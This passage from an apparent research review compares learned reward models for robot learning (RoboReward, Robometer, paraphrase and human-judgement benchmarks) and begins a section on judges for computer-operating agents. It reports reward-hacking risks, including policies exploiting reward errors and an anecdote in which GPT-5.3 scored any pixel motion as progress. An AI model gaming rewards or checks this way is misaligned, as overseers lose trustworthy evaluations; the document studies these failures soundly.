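Small differences between papers mean little, because teams use different prompts and numbers of frames. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, got an error of 0.63 from GPT-6 Astra, compared with Leng's 0.554. In their two-step method, the VLM first describes the video without being told the robot's task, then grades the description against the instruction. Differences in setup also affect the results for RoboReward 8B, whose starting error on RoboArena was 0.996 in *Robo2Process* (2026), well above the 0.768 its developers measured.

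RoboReward did less well in tests outside RoboRewardBench. Memmel and colleagues recorded successes and failures on 14 new tasks with a two-armed robot, such as building a tower of five blocks or measuring out exactly 16 grams of coffee. They measured how well each model's scores ranked successes above failures, on a scale from −1 to 1. RoboReward scored 0.43, about the same as asking Gemini 3 Flash for progress scores. The two-step method with Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67. Both sizes of RoboReward had beaten an untrained Gemini 3 Flash on RoboRewardBench, so at least some of that advantage depended on familiar robots or tasks. Memmel and colleagues designed this test alongside their own method, so the test may have favoured that method.

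The larger RoboReward model's advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar data either. Liang and colleagues found that the 4B and 8B versions performed similarly there, although the 8B version did much better on RoboRewardBench. They suspect that larger models do better on the benchmark because it uses five fixed grades and evaluates models only on the final frame.

### Two tasks on a real robot

RoboReward also used the 8B model to train a real WidowX robot arm. One task was to pick up a toy monkey and put it on a yellow towel, and the other was to pull open a drawer. The robot started from a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The training method, DSRL, leaves this policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. The robot can therefore learn to choose better among movements the policy already produces, but not to make entirely new ones. This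 probably also limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward.

Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, with a single reward at the end of each episode. An episode could last up to 70 steps, so the robot made at least 86 attempts. The team compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, and with a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then tested each policy in 20 trials per task:

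| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Some of Gemini's errors were easy for a person to spot. It gave a 5 when the gripper had slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer was still shut, and another 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel. It gave a 2 when the robot had opened the drawer. When the team asked Gemini to describe the closed-drawer video, it named the objects correctly but said the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled. The model seems to have described what usually happens next.

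Twenty trials are enough to show that training with RoboReward helped. On the monkey task, successes rose from 1 to 10 out of 20. If the two policies were equally good, a difference that large would appear by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The rise from 2 to 16 on the drawer task is even stronger evidence. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini is fairly convincing on the monkey task (10 successes against 2), but only borderline on the drawer task (16 against 9).

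There were too few trials to establish how close RoboReward comes to human rewards. The policy trained with RoboReward succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The policy trained with a person's rewards succeeded 15 times, but two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in five. On the drawer task, the difference was two trials.

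More trials of the same policies would narrow these ranges, but only training the policies again would show how much the results depend on luck during training. Two short tasks on one arm are also weak evidence about other robots, especially since RoboReward's training data included 3,826 examples from the same type of arm.

The team notes that the more accurate model on RoboRewardBench also trained the better policies here, in line with the Robomimic study. But with only two reward models, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance. A stronger test would train policies with several reward models whose benchmark errors are close together, on robots that none of them had seen.

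## Robometer: progress, success and preference from one network

RoboReward gives a finished episode a single grade, but a robot can often learn faster if it also gets a score at each step. Labelling each frame of a successful demonstration by its position in the video provides these scores with almost no effort. There is no comparable rule for failures. Suppose a robot carries a cup halfway to a tray and drops it. Its progress after the drop might be 0, because the cup is back on the table, or higher, because the cup has landed closer to the tray. Two annotators could reasonably disagree on the score, but both would rank the attempt below one that ended with the cup on the tray.

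Robometer, which Liang and colleagues presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, is a single network built on the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. It returns a progress score and a success probability for each frame of a video, and a preference between two videos. It learns progress mostly from demonstrations and uses failures mostly in comparisons.

### The order of the tokens

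Each training input consists of an instruction and two videos, A and B, in one sequence:

instruction, A₁, P₁, A₂, P₂, …, A₈, P₈, separator, B₁, B₂, …, B₈, C

Here A₁ stands for all the image vectors of video A's first frame, and so on. P₁ to P₈ are progress tokens and C is the preference token. These tokens carry no content of their own, but during training the network learns to collect at their positions the information the reward heads use. The progress and success heads each take the output vector at every P, and the preference head takes the one at C. All three heads are small multi-layer perceptrons.

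A causal mask stops every position from attending to later ones, so P₃ can use the instruction and the first three frames of video A, but not the fourth. Without the mask, the network could raise its score for frame 3 because frame 8 shows the cup on the tray. Scores that depend on later frames would be useless to a robot in the middle of an attempt, because it doesn't have those frames yet.

The mask also explains why video B has no progress tokens. They would come after video A in the sequence, so their scores could depend on video A. C comes last and can attend to both videos. For any given input, the comparison can't change video A's progress scores. It affects them only through training, because all the losses update the same underlying model.

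Both videos in a comparison have eight frames, however long the recordings were. If failed attempts tend to run until a time limit and successful ones stop early, a network could otherwise predict most preferences from length alone. During training, the team picks a random start and end in each recording and takes eight evenly spaced frames between them. When the model scores a live attempt, the sample always includes the first frame and the current one.

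Eight frames can miss a brief event in a long task. In a 240-step attempt, for example, the frames are about 34 steps apart. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model on very long tasks. They also found that the model's progress score for a robot making coffee tended to stall when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when the instruction spelled out the steps.

### Three losses and ten bins

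The total loss is a plain sum:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The preference loss is the binary cross-entropy of the probability that video A is better. Liang and colleagues tried doubling the weight of either the preference or the progress loss in simulation, and equal weights worked best.

For progress, the network spreads its probability over ten bins. The model that Liang and colleagues released has ten evenly spaced bin centres between 0 and 1. If the outermost centres lie exactly at 0 and 1, neighbouring centres are 1/9 apart. (The other natural arrangement, with centres from 0.05 to 0.95, would keep the weighted average from ever reaching 1.)

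Take frame 3 of 8 in a demonstration. Its target is 3/8, or 0.375, which lies between the centres 3/9 and 4/9. It is 37.5 percent of the way from the lower centre to the upper one, so the upper bin gets a weight of 0.375 and the lower bin 0.625. Suppose the network gives the lower bin a probability of 0.5 and the upper bin 0.3. The cross-entropy is

−(0.625 log 0.5 + 0.375 log 0.3) = 0.88

The lowest possible loss for this frame is 0.66, because the target is split between two bins. The progress loss is the average of the losses for the eight frames.

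The success label is 0 for frames before completion and 1 for frames after it. Unfinished frames far outnumber finished ones, so the loss gives the finished ones more weight. The loss leaves out frames just before completion, where even a person might not be able to tell whether the task is done.

Both kinds of label depend on when the task ended, which is often before the recording ends because operators let the arm return to its resting position or stop the camera late. The team watched ten episodes from each data source and set a single cutoff for that source, such as 95 percent of the way through each recording for DROID, a large collection of demonstrations with a Franka arm. Frames after the cutoff count as finished. This took about two minutes per source, but the method assumes that episodes from one source end in roughly the same way.

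When recordings lack usable progress labels, Robometer uses them only for preferences. These recordings include 108,118 episodes from the Galaxea R1 Lite, a two-armed robot, and 37,030 videos of people in kitchens. A model trained only on progress would need new labels to use them.

### Where the pairs come from

Nobody compared videos by hand for Robometer. The training code builds the pairs in three ways:

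| Pair | Preferred video | Other video | Progress labels for the other video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse attempts | A success, or the attempt with the higher human score | A worse attempt at the same instruction | Usually none |
| Mismatched instruction | The video that belongs to the instruction | A video of a different task | 0 throughout |
| Rewound video | Part of a demonstration, played forwards | The same part, with some or all of it reversed | Fall wherever the video runs backwards |

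Training on pairs of better and worse attempts makes unlabelled failures usable, because each pair only has to specify which attempt was worse. In half the pairs for mismatched instructions, both videos come from the same data source. If the two videos always came from different laboratories, the network could learn to match an instruction to the look of a room.

Many of these mismatches are as easy to spot as LOReL's swapped instructions, but Robometer's data also includes RoboReward's training examples, whose rewritten instructions create subtler mismatches. Even so, *CriticHack* later documented wrong-object errors in Robometer.

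Rewinding comes from ReWiND, a 2025 reward model by some of the same researchers. If the code picks frames 5, 12 and 20 of a demonstration in which a gripper lifts a cup, the preferred clip runs from frame 5 to frame 20. The rewound clip does the same and then plays backward to frame 12, so the cup rises and sinks, and the progress labels rise and fall with it. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls while the gripper stays where it is. Rewinding therefore teaches the network that progress can be lost, but only shows it losses that look like a demonstration played backward.

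Liang and colleagues removed one kind of training pair at a time to measure how much each contributes. They scored each version on how well it ranked attempts on unfamiliar robots, with 1 being perfect. The full model scored 0.64. It scored 0.59 without worse attempts, 0.56 without mismatched instructions, and 0.48 without rewinding.

The whole dataset, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 episodes from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. About 140,000 episodes, or 13 percent, come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. The real failures needed some cleaning. In one collection, SOAR, a VLM had produced the success labels, and they were very noisy. The team filtered them with another VLM, which removed 45 percent of SOAR's episodes.

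Training took two days on four H200 processors and used 6,500 batches of 64 pairs, or 416,000 pairs in total. That is too few to include each of the million episodes even once, so the variety of the data probably matters more here than the number of episodes.

### A test on robots the models had not seen

RoboRewardBench tests new tasks on familiar robots. For a harder test, Liang and colleagues recorded their own episodes at three universities, with tasks such as folding a towel, unzipping a pencil case and stirring a pot. According to the main text, there are 976 episodes and six embodiments, one of which is human hands. Three of the six don't appear in RBM-1M. An appendix table lists only 571 episodes and five robots, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. No model in the comparison was trained on any of these recordings.

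Each episode is labeled failed, suboptimal or successful. The main measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares pairs of episodes of the same task. A pair counts as 1 if the model's final scores rank the better episode higher, −1 if they rank it lower and 0 if they tie. The correlation is the average of these values. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.64 means that the model ranks 82 percent of pairs correctly.

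| Model | Training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | RBM-1M | 0.64 |
| Robometer | RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's data | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's data | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B, without its usual goal image | Its own, about 100,000 episodes | 0.45 |
| TOPReward | No reward training | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | RBM-1M | 0.01 |

The running text prints 0.66 for Robometer, but the results for the separate sets of recordings average 0.64, as in the table.

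Robometer and RoboReward 4B start from the same VLM, so the table lets us roughly divide Robometer's lead between its training method and its larger dataset. The method adds 0.05 when both models train on the same data, and the larger dataset adds another 0.09. Part of the 0.05 may come from Robometer's finer scale, since RoboReward has only five grades and ties get no credit.

The average gives equal weight to six sets of recordings, and four of them have 36 episodes or fewer. Weighting them by the episode counts in the appendix brings Robometer down to about 0.58 and RoboReward 4B to about 0.46, so Robometer's lead doesn't depend on the small sets, but it does vary from robot to robot. On one set of 24 episodes the two models tied at 0.63, and on a pair of small Koch arms Robometer scored only 0.48.

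The preference head did better at telling tasks apart than at judging quality. Given an instruction and two videos of different tasks, it chose the right video 97.6 percent of the time. Given a better and a worse attempt at the same task, it chose the better one 82.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini, given only the final frames, scored 65.1 and 55.5 percent.

### Adding preferences and failures

To find out which parts of the method matter, Liang and colleagues also trained smaller versions in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They started with 1,709 successful demonstrations, then added the preference loss, and then added 1,929 failures. The test used LIBERO-90, a group of tasks that none of these versions had trained on. They repeated the comparison with RBM-1M and the new recordings. These are the rank correlations:

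| Version | LIBERO-90 | New recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failures | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preferences, with failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| The same losses with ReWiND's architecture | −0.14 | 0.01 |

On the new recordings, training with mismatched instructions and rewound videos raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Failures made a bigger difference in LIBERO, but there the team had produced them, in both the training and test sets, by adding random noise to the movements of successful demonstrations. The score of 0.92 therefore partly reflects training on the same kind of failure that appears in the test.

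Checking only whether scores rise over a successful video, as in the first TOPReward test, would have missed most of this, because on LIBERO-90 the scores from the version trained only on progress already had a correlation of 0.96 with time.

On the new recordings, even the full model's final progress score was on average only 0.32 higher for successes than for failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to have a separate success head. Removing that head also lowered the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.60, so it seems to help the rest of the network a little.

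Having the preference token attend to both videos also improved rank correlation. When Liang and colleagues used the usual Bradley-Terry approach of scoring each video separately, the correlation was 0.33, about half as high.

Reward models that were better at ranking also led to faster learning in the two simulated tasks where the team checked this, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies learned fastest with the full LIBERO model, needing a quarter to half as much practice as policies rewarded only for success. However, both tasks consist of pushing something shut, and the team chose them because policies can eventually learn them from the success reward alone.

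### Does a reward model need a large VLM?

Liang and colleagues conclude from the last row of their ablation table that a large model pretrained on images and text is essential. That row tests ReWiND's architecture, which trains a transformer on the outputs of a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, and a frozen text encoder, MiniLM. They enlarged the transformer to 500 million parameters and trained it with Robometer's losses and data, but it ranked attempts no better than chance.

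The comparison changes several things at once. The ReWiND network is smaller, it has to learn the connection between words and images from robot data alone, and it seems to receive each frame as a single vector. That vector may not preserve the gripper's position relative to the cup, and if it doesn't, no transformer on top could recover that position.

A much smaller network can work when it keeps that information. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained one on 24 simulated tasks, nearly all from an updated version of Meta-World. The network takes a description of the goal and two images, one from a camera on the gripper. A frozen encoder with only 21 million parameters, DINOv3, turns each image into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors. The network reduces each vector to four numbers and keeps the whole grid, which gives 4,096 numbers per image. Four layers turn these numbers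 into a score. The goal description enters through FiLM, as in AGILE.

Krack and colleagues had better labels than most, because the simulator has a handwritten reward for every state. They used a Bradley-Terry-style loss to train the network on pairs of states from the same task, so that it would rank the state with the higher reward first. The data came from only 770 episodes. Skilled policies controlled the robot in some episodes and it moved randomly in others, so the training data also included the clumsy behaviour seen early in reinforcement learning.

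On familiar tasks, the network ordered 93 percent of pairs correctly, and paraphrasing the instruction lowered this by 0.2 percentage points. The team also tested it on closing a drawer, a task left out of training, although the training included opening one. It ordered 51 percent of those pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Krack and colleagues' explanation is that the true reward for closing the drawer is nearly always zero in random episodes, while the network's score keeps changing. This helps explain why the rank correlation within episodes fell from 0.82 to 0.47. It explains the accuracy less well if the team still counted only pairs whose true rewards clearly differ. The network did better on episodes from a skilled policy, where the rank correlation was 0.72, so some of what it had learned carried over.

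The policies trained only on tasks that the reward model had been trained on. Krack and colleagues added the change in the model's score, with the discount correction that *Robo-Dopamine* uses, to a true success signal. The policies solved most of the eight tasks within a million steps with this combined reward, but only some of them with the success signal alone. Because the combined reward included the true signal, the experiment didn't test whether policies could learn a task from the model's score alone.

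*Rewarding DINO* makes a good case that a small network is enough for a fixed set of tasks with clear camera views and dense labels. Its result on the unseen drawer task fits the view that general reward models need broader pretraining, but 770 episodes are too few to be conclusive. Nobody has trained this architecture on RBM-1M or tested it on Robometer's recordings.

A large VLM isn't sufficient on its own. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen3-VL, without Robometer's training, on RoboFAC, a collection of about 10,700 mostly failed episodes. The resulting model had a rank correlation of 0.10, while Robometer scored 0.44 before any training on RoboFAC and 0.80 after it. Robometer's ability to judge those failures evidently came mostly from reward training on other robots.

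### Forty minutes of practice on a real robot

In the strongest test, the models supplied the rewards for training a robot. A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. It started from π0, a general robot policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time, and trained with DSRL, as in the RoboReward experiments. Training took 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and people intervened only to reset the scene.

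The reward model supplied the reward and determined when an episode ended. At each step the robot received −1 plus the progress score, so staying near the goal could never yield more than 0 per step. An episode ended when the success head's probability exceeded 0.6, and the −1 didn't apply to that last step. With RoboReward 4B as the reward model, an episode ended when it gave a grade of 5.

After training, Liang and colleagues tested each policy in 20 trials. The one trained with Robometer succeeded in 85 percent of them and the one trained with RoboReward in 55 percent. That is 17 trials against 11, a difference that two equally good policies would show about one time in twelve. What happened during training is more convincing:

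| Reward model | Real successes detected | Failures counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. Under these rules, the robot then gets a positive reward for the wrong object and the episode ends, so it avoids the penalty for every remaining step and loses the chance to find the bowl.

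The setup suited Robometer better than RoboReward, which was trained to grade finished episodes but here had to judge unfinished attempts. A single incorrect score of 5 was enough to end an episode. The table also leaves out the successes that each model missed.

Despite the zero, Robometer can make frequent mistakes. In a separate test, the team used its progress and success scores to detect failures in 100 recorded episodes of seven other tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the scores caught 77 percent of the failures and raised a false alarm for 30 percent of the successes. For folding a towel, they caught only 54 percent of the failures.

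RoboReward's errors did more harm in a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model's score determined when the robot could move on to the lid. π0 tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a 5, so the robot moved on and got little signal to improve the first stage. The success rate stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward but rose to 70 percent with Robometer. With 20 trials each, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

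Robometer can also help a policy without training it further. Liang and colleagues combined it with DreamZero, a model that generates short videos of what might happen next, together with the actions that would lead there. The task was to put an ice cream on a pink plate among plates of several colours, and DreamZero usually chose the wrong plate. When DreamZero generated six possible futures and the robot carried out the actions for the one to which Robometer gave the highest progress score, successes rose from 2 to 7 in ten trials. Each decision took about 28 seconds, nearly all spent generating the videos.

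## Reworded instructions and bad behaviour: two tests of current models

Robometer's progress score for a coffee-making robot depended on how much detail the instruction gave, although a person watching would judge the robot almost the same either way. Two studies from 2026 measured how far reward models differ from human judgement. The first kept each video fixed and reworded its instruction. The second compared the models' rankings with those of people who had scored robots' real attempts, including clumsy and unsafe ones.

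### One video, nine wordings

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROBORMBENCH, a benchmark with 2,390 episodes from real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions, or about nine per episode. The paraphrases are lexical, syntactic or action-goal. A lexical paraphrase of "put the red cup on the tray" might be "place the red mug on the tray", and a syntactic one might be "take the red cup and put it on the tray". An action-goal paraphrase presumably switches between the movement and its result, as in "make sure the red cup is on the tray".

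The team verified the paraphrases, which is essential because a rewording can change the task, and then the score should change too. For example, "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" mean the same thing in some kitchens but not in others.

If the paraphrases are valid, any difference between a model's scores for the same video is an error. Suppose a model gives one video progress scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 under three wordings. The spread is 0.6, and if the training code counts anything above 0.5 as a success, the video succeeds under the first two wordings and fails under the third. Each episode also has a correct progress label, so the benchmark can show which scores are wrong. Without labels, a model that gave every video 0.5 would appear to make no errors, because its scores would never change with the wording.

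Jeung and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instruction alone could change a model's verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. They call this instability widespread and severe across proprietary and open VLMs. It grew as the rewrites moved further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained on robot episodes were substantially more stable, as Krack and colleagues' small network had been on familiar tasks.

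A reward model's scores could also be stable because the instruction has little effect on them. Ruling this out requires changing the instruction's meaning as well as its wording. Memmel and colleagues did this by pairing videos with instructions for other tasks. The trained reward models scored these mismatched pairs lower than correct ones, while most of the untrained methods often rewarded them too. The trained models' stability therefore doesn't seem to result from the instruction having little effect, although whole-task mismatches are easier to detect than a change from "red" to "blue".

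Irrelevant details other than wording may also affect a VLM's verdict. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark set in small grid worlds, reports that verdicts change with the order of the evidence and the way the scene is drawn. The paper suggests that VLMs may not reliably track how each action changes the world. If so, a model could be relying on the wording when it cannot determine what happened.

### What a flipped verdict does to training

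Suppose a policy puts the red cup on the tray in 20 percent of its attempts and holds it just above the tray in the other 80 percent. With the instruction "put the red cup on the tray", the reward model gives a reward of 1 to the finished attempts and 0 to the hovering ones. With "place the red cup on the tray", it gives 1 to both kinds of attempt.

Many training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average. With "put", the average is 0.2, so finishing is 0.8 above it and hovering is 0.2 below. Training therefore makes finishing more common. With "place", every attempt earns the average, so training does not discourage hovering. If the policy can hover sooner than it can finish, discounting even favours hovering.

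Mixing the two wordings during training gives finishing a higher average reward (1) than hovering (0.5), but it may not prevent hovering, because the policy also receives the instruction as input. The policy can maximise its reward under both wordings by learning to finish when the instruction contains "put" and to hover when it contains "place".

Robot policies already treat some paraphrases as different tasks. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) reports that the policy π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100 percent of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2 percent when told to "switch on the hot plate". In *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), policies' success rates fell by 22 to 52 percentage points when instructions were paraphrased, and synonyms for objects caused the most harm. Both papers tested how policies choose actions rather than how reward models score them,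 but a policy this sensitive to wording could easily pick up a reward model's quirks about wording.

One possible remedy is to train reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues did this in *reWordBench* (2025) with models that judge written answers. The training roughly halved the damage from transformed inputs on one difficult group of test questions, and it also made the models more robust to other kinds of change. A video reward model could be trained the same way, provided it also saw near-identical instructions with different meanings. Otherwise it might learn to give "red cup" and "blue cup" the same score.

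Adding paraphrases to the training data may not be enough. Cui tested π0, a policy trained partly on rephrased instructions, and found that its success still varied by up to 61 points with the wording. To address this, Cui rewrites the instruction and leaves the policy unchanged. A language model derives ten to twenty rules from evidence of which phrasings worked on a few training tasks, then uses them to rewrite each new instruction once before the robot starts. On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, this raised π0's success by 16 to 27 percent relative to its starting level.

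Rewriting every instruction into one standard form should also work for a reward model, and Gumbsch and colleagues' search for better instructions is already a version of this idea. It would remove contradictions between the scores for paraphrases, but it wouldn't show whether the score for the standard form is right.

### When people and reward models disagree about a robot

Paraphrase tests can't reveal an error that a model makes under every wording. Tian and colleagues looked for errors of this kind by comparing reward models with human judgements. They examined three models, each built in a different way:

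- ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations and artificial failures made from them, in this case from Open X-Embodiment.
- GVL uses an untrained VLM, in this case GPT-5. It shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't assume that later frames show more progress, then asks for a score for each one.
- Robo-Dopamine is a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress. It also receives a picture of the goal, which the team took from a successful episode and then left out of the test.

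The human judgements are RoboArena's 0-to-100 scores. For each task, the system runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions without revealing which is which. For one pair of attempts, the evaluator also picks the better one and gives a reason, such as a firmer grasp or a risky contact.

Tian and colleagues used 723 such tasks with two to six attempts each. For every pair of attempts that humans had scored differently, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the humans did. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

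| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 72–77% |
| Reorient an object | 68 | Low to mid 60s |
| Pour | 30 | Low to mid 60s |
| Use a tool | 47 | 52–62% |

The ranges cover the three reward models. The remaining tasks involved pushing or pulling, opening or closing, and stacking. The overall decline is clear, but the exact figures for the harder categories are uncertain. If each tool-use task gave one independent pair, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. Tasks with more attempts give more pairs, but those pairs overlap.

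The team concludes that the models systematically over-reward three kinds of behaviour: unsafe contact, poor execution, and shortcuts that only look like completing the task. In one example, recorded on the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

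These examples are better evidence of excessive reward than the accuracy figures, which measure only whether the model puts attempts in the right order. If people score three attempts 20, 60 and 90, a model that scores them 70, 80 and 95 gets every pair right but badly overrates the worst attempt. A model can also get pairs wrong because it scores good attempts too low. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a reward can be useful even if it is uncalibrated, meaning that the absolute level of its scores is unreliable.

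The way Tian and colleagues totalled the scores may also explain part of the disagreement. They added up a model's rewards over all the steps of an attempt. If a robot succeeds in ten steps, with scores rising evenly from 0.1 to 1.0, its total is 5.5. If another robot climbs to 0.6 in the first six steps and stays there for fourteen more, its total is 10.5. The failed attempt gets the higher total, although its score never rose above 0.6. This happens only if the recordings differ in length, and the team doesn't mention making them equal.

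A brief accident also has little effect on a summed score. If a model gives 0 to the one frame out of twenty that shows a collision, the total falls by at most one frame's score. For the collision to change the ranking, the model would have to keep the score low afterwards, even as the lid moves closer to the table, but nothing in a score that measures only progress would keep it low.

### Showing the model real failures

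Tian and colleagues argue that the models have seen too few real failures. To test this, they gave GVL examples of bad behaviour in its prompt, without retraining it. There were three versions:

1. **Descriptions only.** A language model condensed the evaluators' comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go.
2. **Descriptions and videos.** The prompt also included frames from real failures.
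3. **Descriptions, videos and scores.** The prompt also showed what reward each moment of a failure should get.

RoboArena has no scores for individual moments, so the team used GVL to produce them. GVL scored the same pair of attempts ten times, with some randomness, and the team kept a set of scores that ranked the pair in the same order as the human evaluator. The scores for the worse attempt became the example.

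Descriptions alone barely helped. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8 percent on pick-and-place and push-or-pull tasks, where failures such as a missed grasp or the wrong object are easy to see, but didn't help with tool use. Adding scores improved accuracy by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. When the robot dropped a wiper in one tool-use video, GVL sharply lowered its score only if the prompt included a scored failure.

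This is promising for such a small change, but the examples came from the same task GVL was judging. An engineer who already has failed attempts at a task and people's opinions of them could expect some benefit. The experiment doesn't show that failures from one task help with another, which is what a general reward model needs. The team also doesn't describe any step to keep the example attempts out of the test. If some were in both, part of the gain would come from showing GVL the answer.

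The gains on the hardest tasks are also small in absolute terms, since ten percentage points on 47 pairs would be about five pairs. The team tried this only with GVL, so there is no direct evidence that ReWiND or Robo-Dopamine would improve if trained on more real failures.

### Too little data, or a standard nobody stated?

The disagreement may also arise because the instruction leaves out part of the evaluator's standard. An evaluator who asks a robot to pour nuts onto a plate expects it not to spill any, but the instruction doesn't include that or specify how many points to deduct for a spill. One evaluator might take off 10 points for three nuts on the table and another might take off 50. A reward model given only the instruction can only estimate the standard, however many failures it was trained on.

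The lid example counts against this explanation, because the instruction explicitly ruled out a collision. The team's GVL prompt also counts against it. In that prompt, the team asked for a score that considers the user's preferences, "including undesired or unsafe behavior", and allowed a score of 0 for a clear safety violation. GPT-5 therefore had at least a general standard and still overrated bad attempts. Adding the condensed comments, which listed specific failures, had little effect.

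That last result is weaker than it looks. The prompt told GPT-5 not to assume that the listed failures had occurred, and to lower a score only if the frame visibly matched one. GPT-5 also judged the frames separately and in random order. A still frame may show nuts on the table, but it can't show whether the robot put the lid down gently, so GPT-5 may have been unable to see some of the listed failures.

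The experiment that worked best can't separate the two explanations. A failure video with scores adds failure data, but it also shows the model how severely the evaluators punish that failure, by example rather than in words. Tian and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving GVL the same number of scored successes, or scored failures from unrelated tasks.

Memmel and colleagues offer a third explanation, that VLMs tend to assume the robot followed the instruction. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next, so the robot earned reward for moving, whatever it did to the shirt.

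Their method, D&A, counters this assumption by giving the VLM that describes the video a list of objects instead of the task. In the second query, the model must write down what the finished task would look like before it scores the description. With Gemini 3.7 Flash on Robometer's new recordings, the rank correlation was 0.49 for a plain request, 0.56 with a written success criterion, and 0.63 with the full method. These figures come from the paper's table; the running text gives larger gains. Stating a standard can therefore help, at least when it concerns what counts as finished.

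The assumption of success also harms training. Memmel and colleagues gave a real robot the instruction "put the fruit in the bowl". Its starting policy kept grasping an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded 10 percent of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for both objects, and after training on those scores the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time. With D&A, which gave no reward for the cone, success reached 100 percent in about 90 minutes. One rule in D&A's prompt tells the VLM not to accept any object other than the one the task names.

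D&A is less suited to the subtler failures. Its score can reflect only what the description mentions, and Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that precise distances and spatial relationships are hard to put into words. The description could easily omit a light knock against a bowl. Memmel and colleagues didn't test the method on Tian and colleagues' examples, so it's unclear how many of those errors came from the assumption of success.

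Tian and colleagues also consider whether the cameras miss important signals such as force, touch and sound, but reply that people can judge these behaviours without them. This is convincing for a spill in plain view, but less convincing if the RoboArena evaluators stood next to the robot, where they could hear a collision or look from another side.

The evidence supports training on failure data, but does not show that its absence is the main cause. Real failures helped Robometer, and RoboReward's artificial ones made little difference on RoboArena, but neither result isolates safety or quality of execution. A fairer test would be to train one model with and without real failures, then compare how the two versions score attempts that all finish the task, some of them carelessly. Robometer would be an obvious candidate because its data already includes failed episodes, but its developers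 would first have to remove the RoboArena recordings it inherited from RoboReward.

Tian and colleagues want companies and laboratories to release collections of failures as large as today's collections of demonstrations. They could build most of these by keeping recordings of failures that already happen during routine operation and debugging, without causing accidents. The team thinks the most useful recordings show behaviour that is dangerous or that people strongly dislike even though it seems to make progress. Simulators and video models could add more failures, which the team sees as a complement to real ones.

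The recordings would also need human judgements. Tian and colleagues call for more test sites like RoboArena, and for benchmarks in which skilled evaluators score each moment of a robot's behaviour. Those evaluators would have to agree on how heavily to penalise a spill or a collision. If they recorded that standard alongside the scores, researchers could test whether a reward model fails because it doesn't detect a mistake or because its instructions don't specify how serious the mistake is.

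## Reward models for agents that operate computers

An agent that operates a computer receives an instruction such as "set the decimal separator as a comma", then repeatedly looks at a screenshot and clicks or types until it declares the task finished. Programmers can often check the result with a script that opens the saved file or reads the setting. But every task needs its own script, and scripts stop working when an application or website changes. Reward models, which researchers in this area call judges, avoid the work of writing and maintaining these scripts. Most are VLMs that read the record of an episode and return success or failure.

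In the 2023 tests on an Android phone, the agent only had to open an app, so a single screenshot was enough to judge the result. Longer tasks are harder to judge, for reasons that rarely apply when judging a robot from camera images.

### What a screenshot shows and leaves out

A small mistake can make an agent fail a task. In one case from *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), the judge accepted the result even though the agent had missed the last few characters of a line of text it had to strike through. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that entered the right number, 50, in the settings of the code editor VS Code, but in the wrong option.

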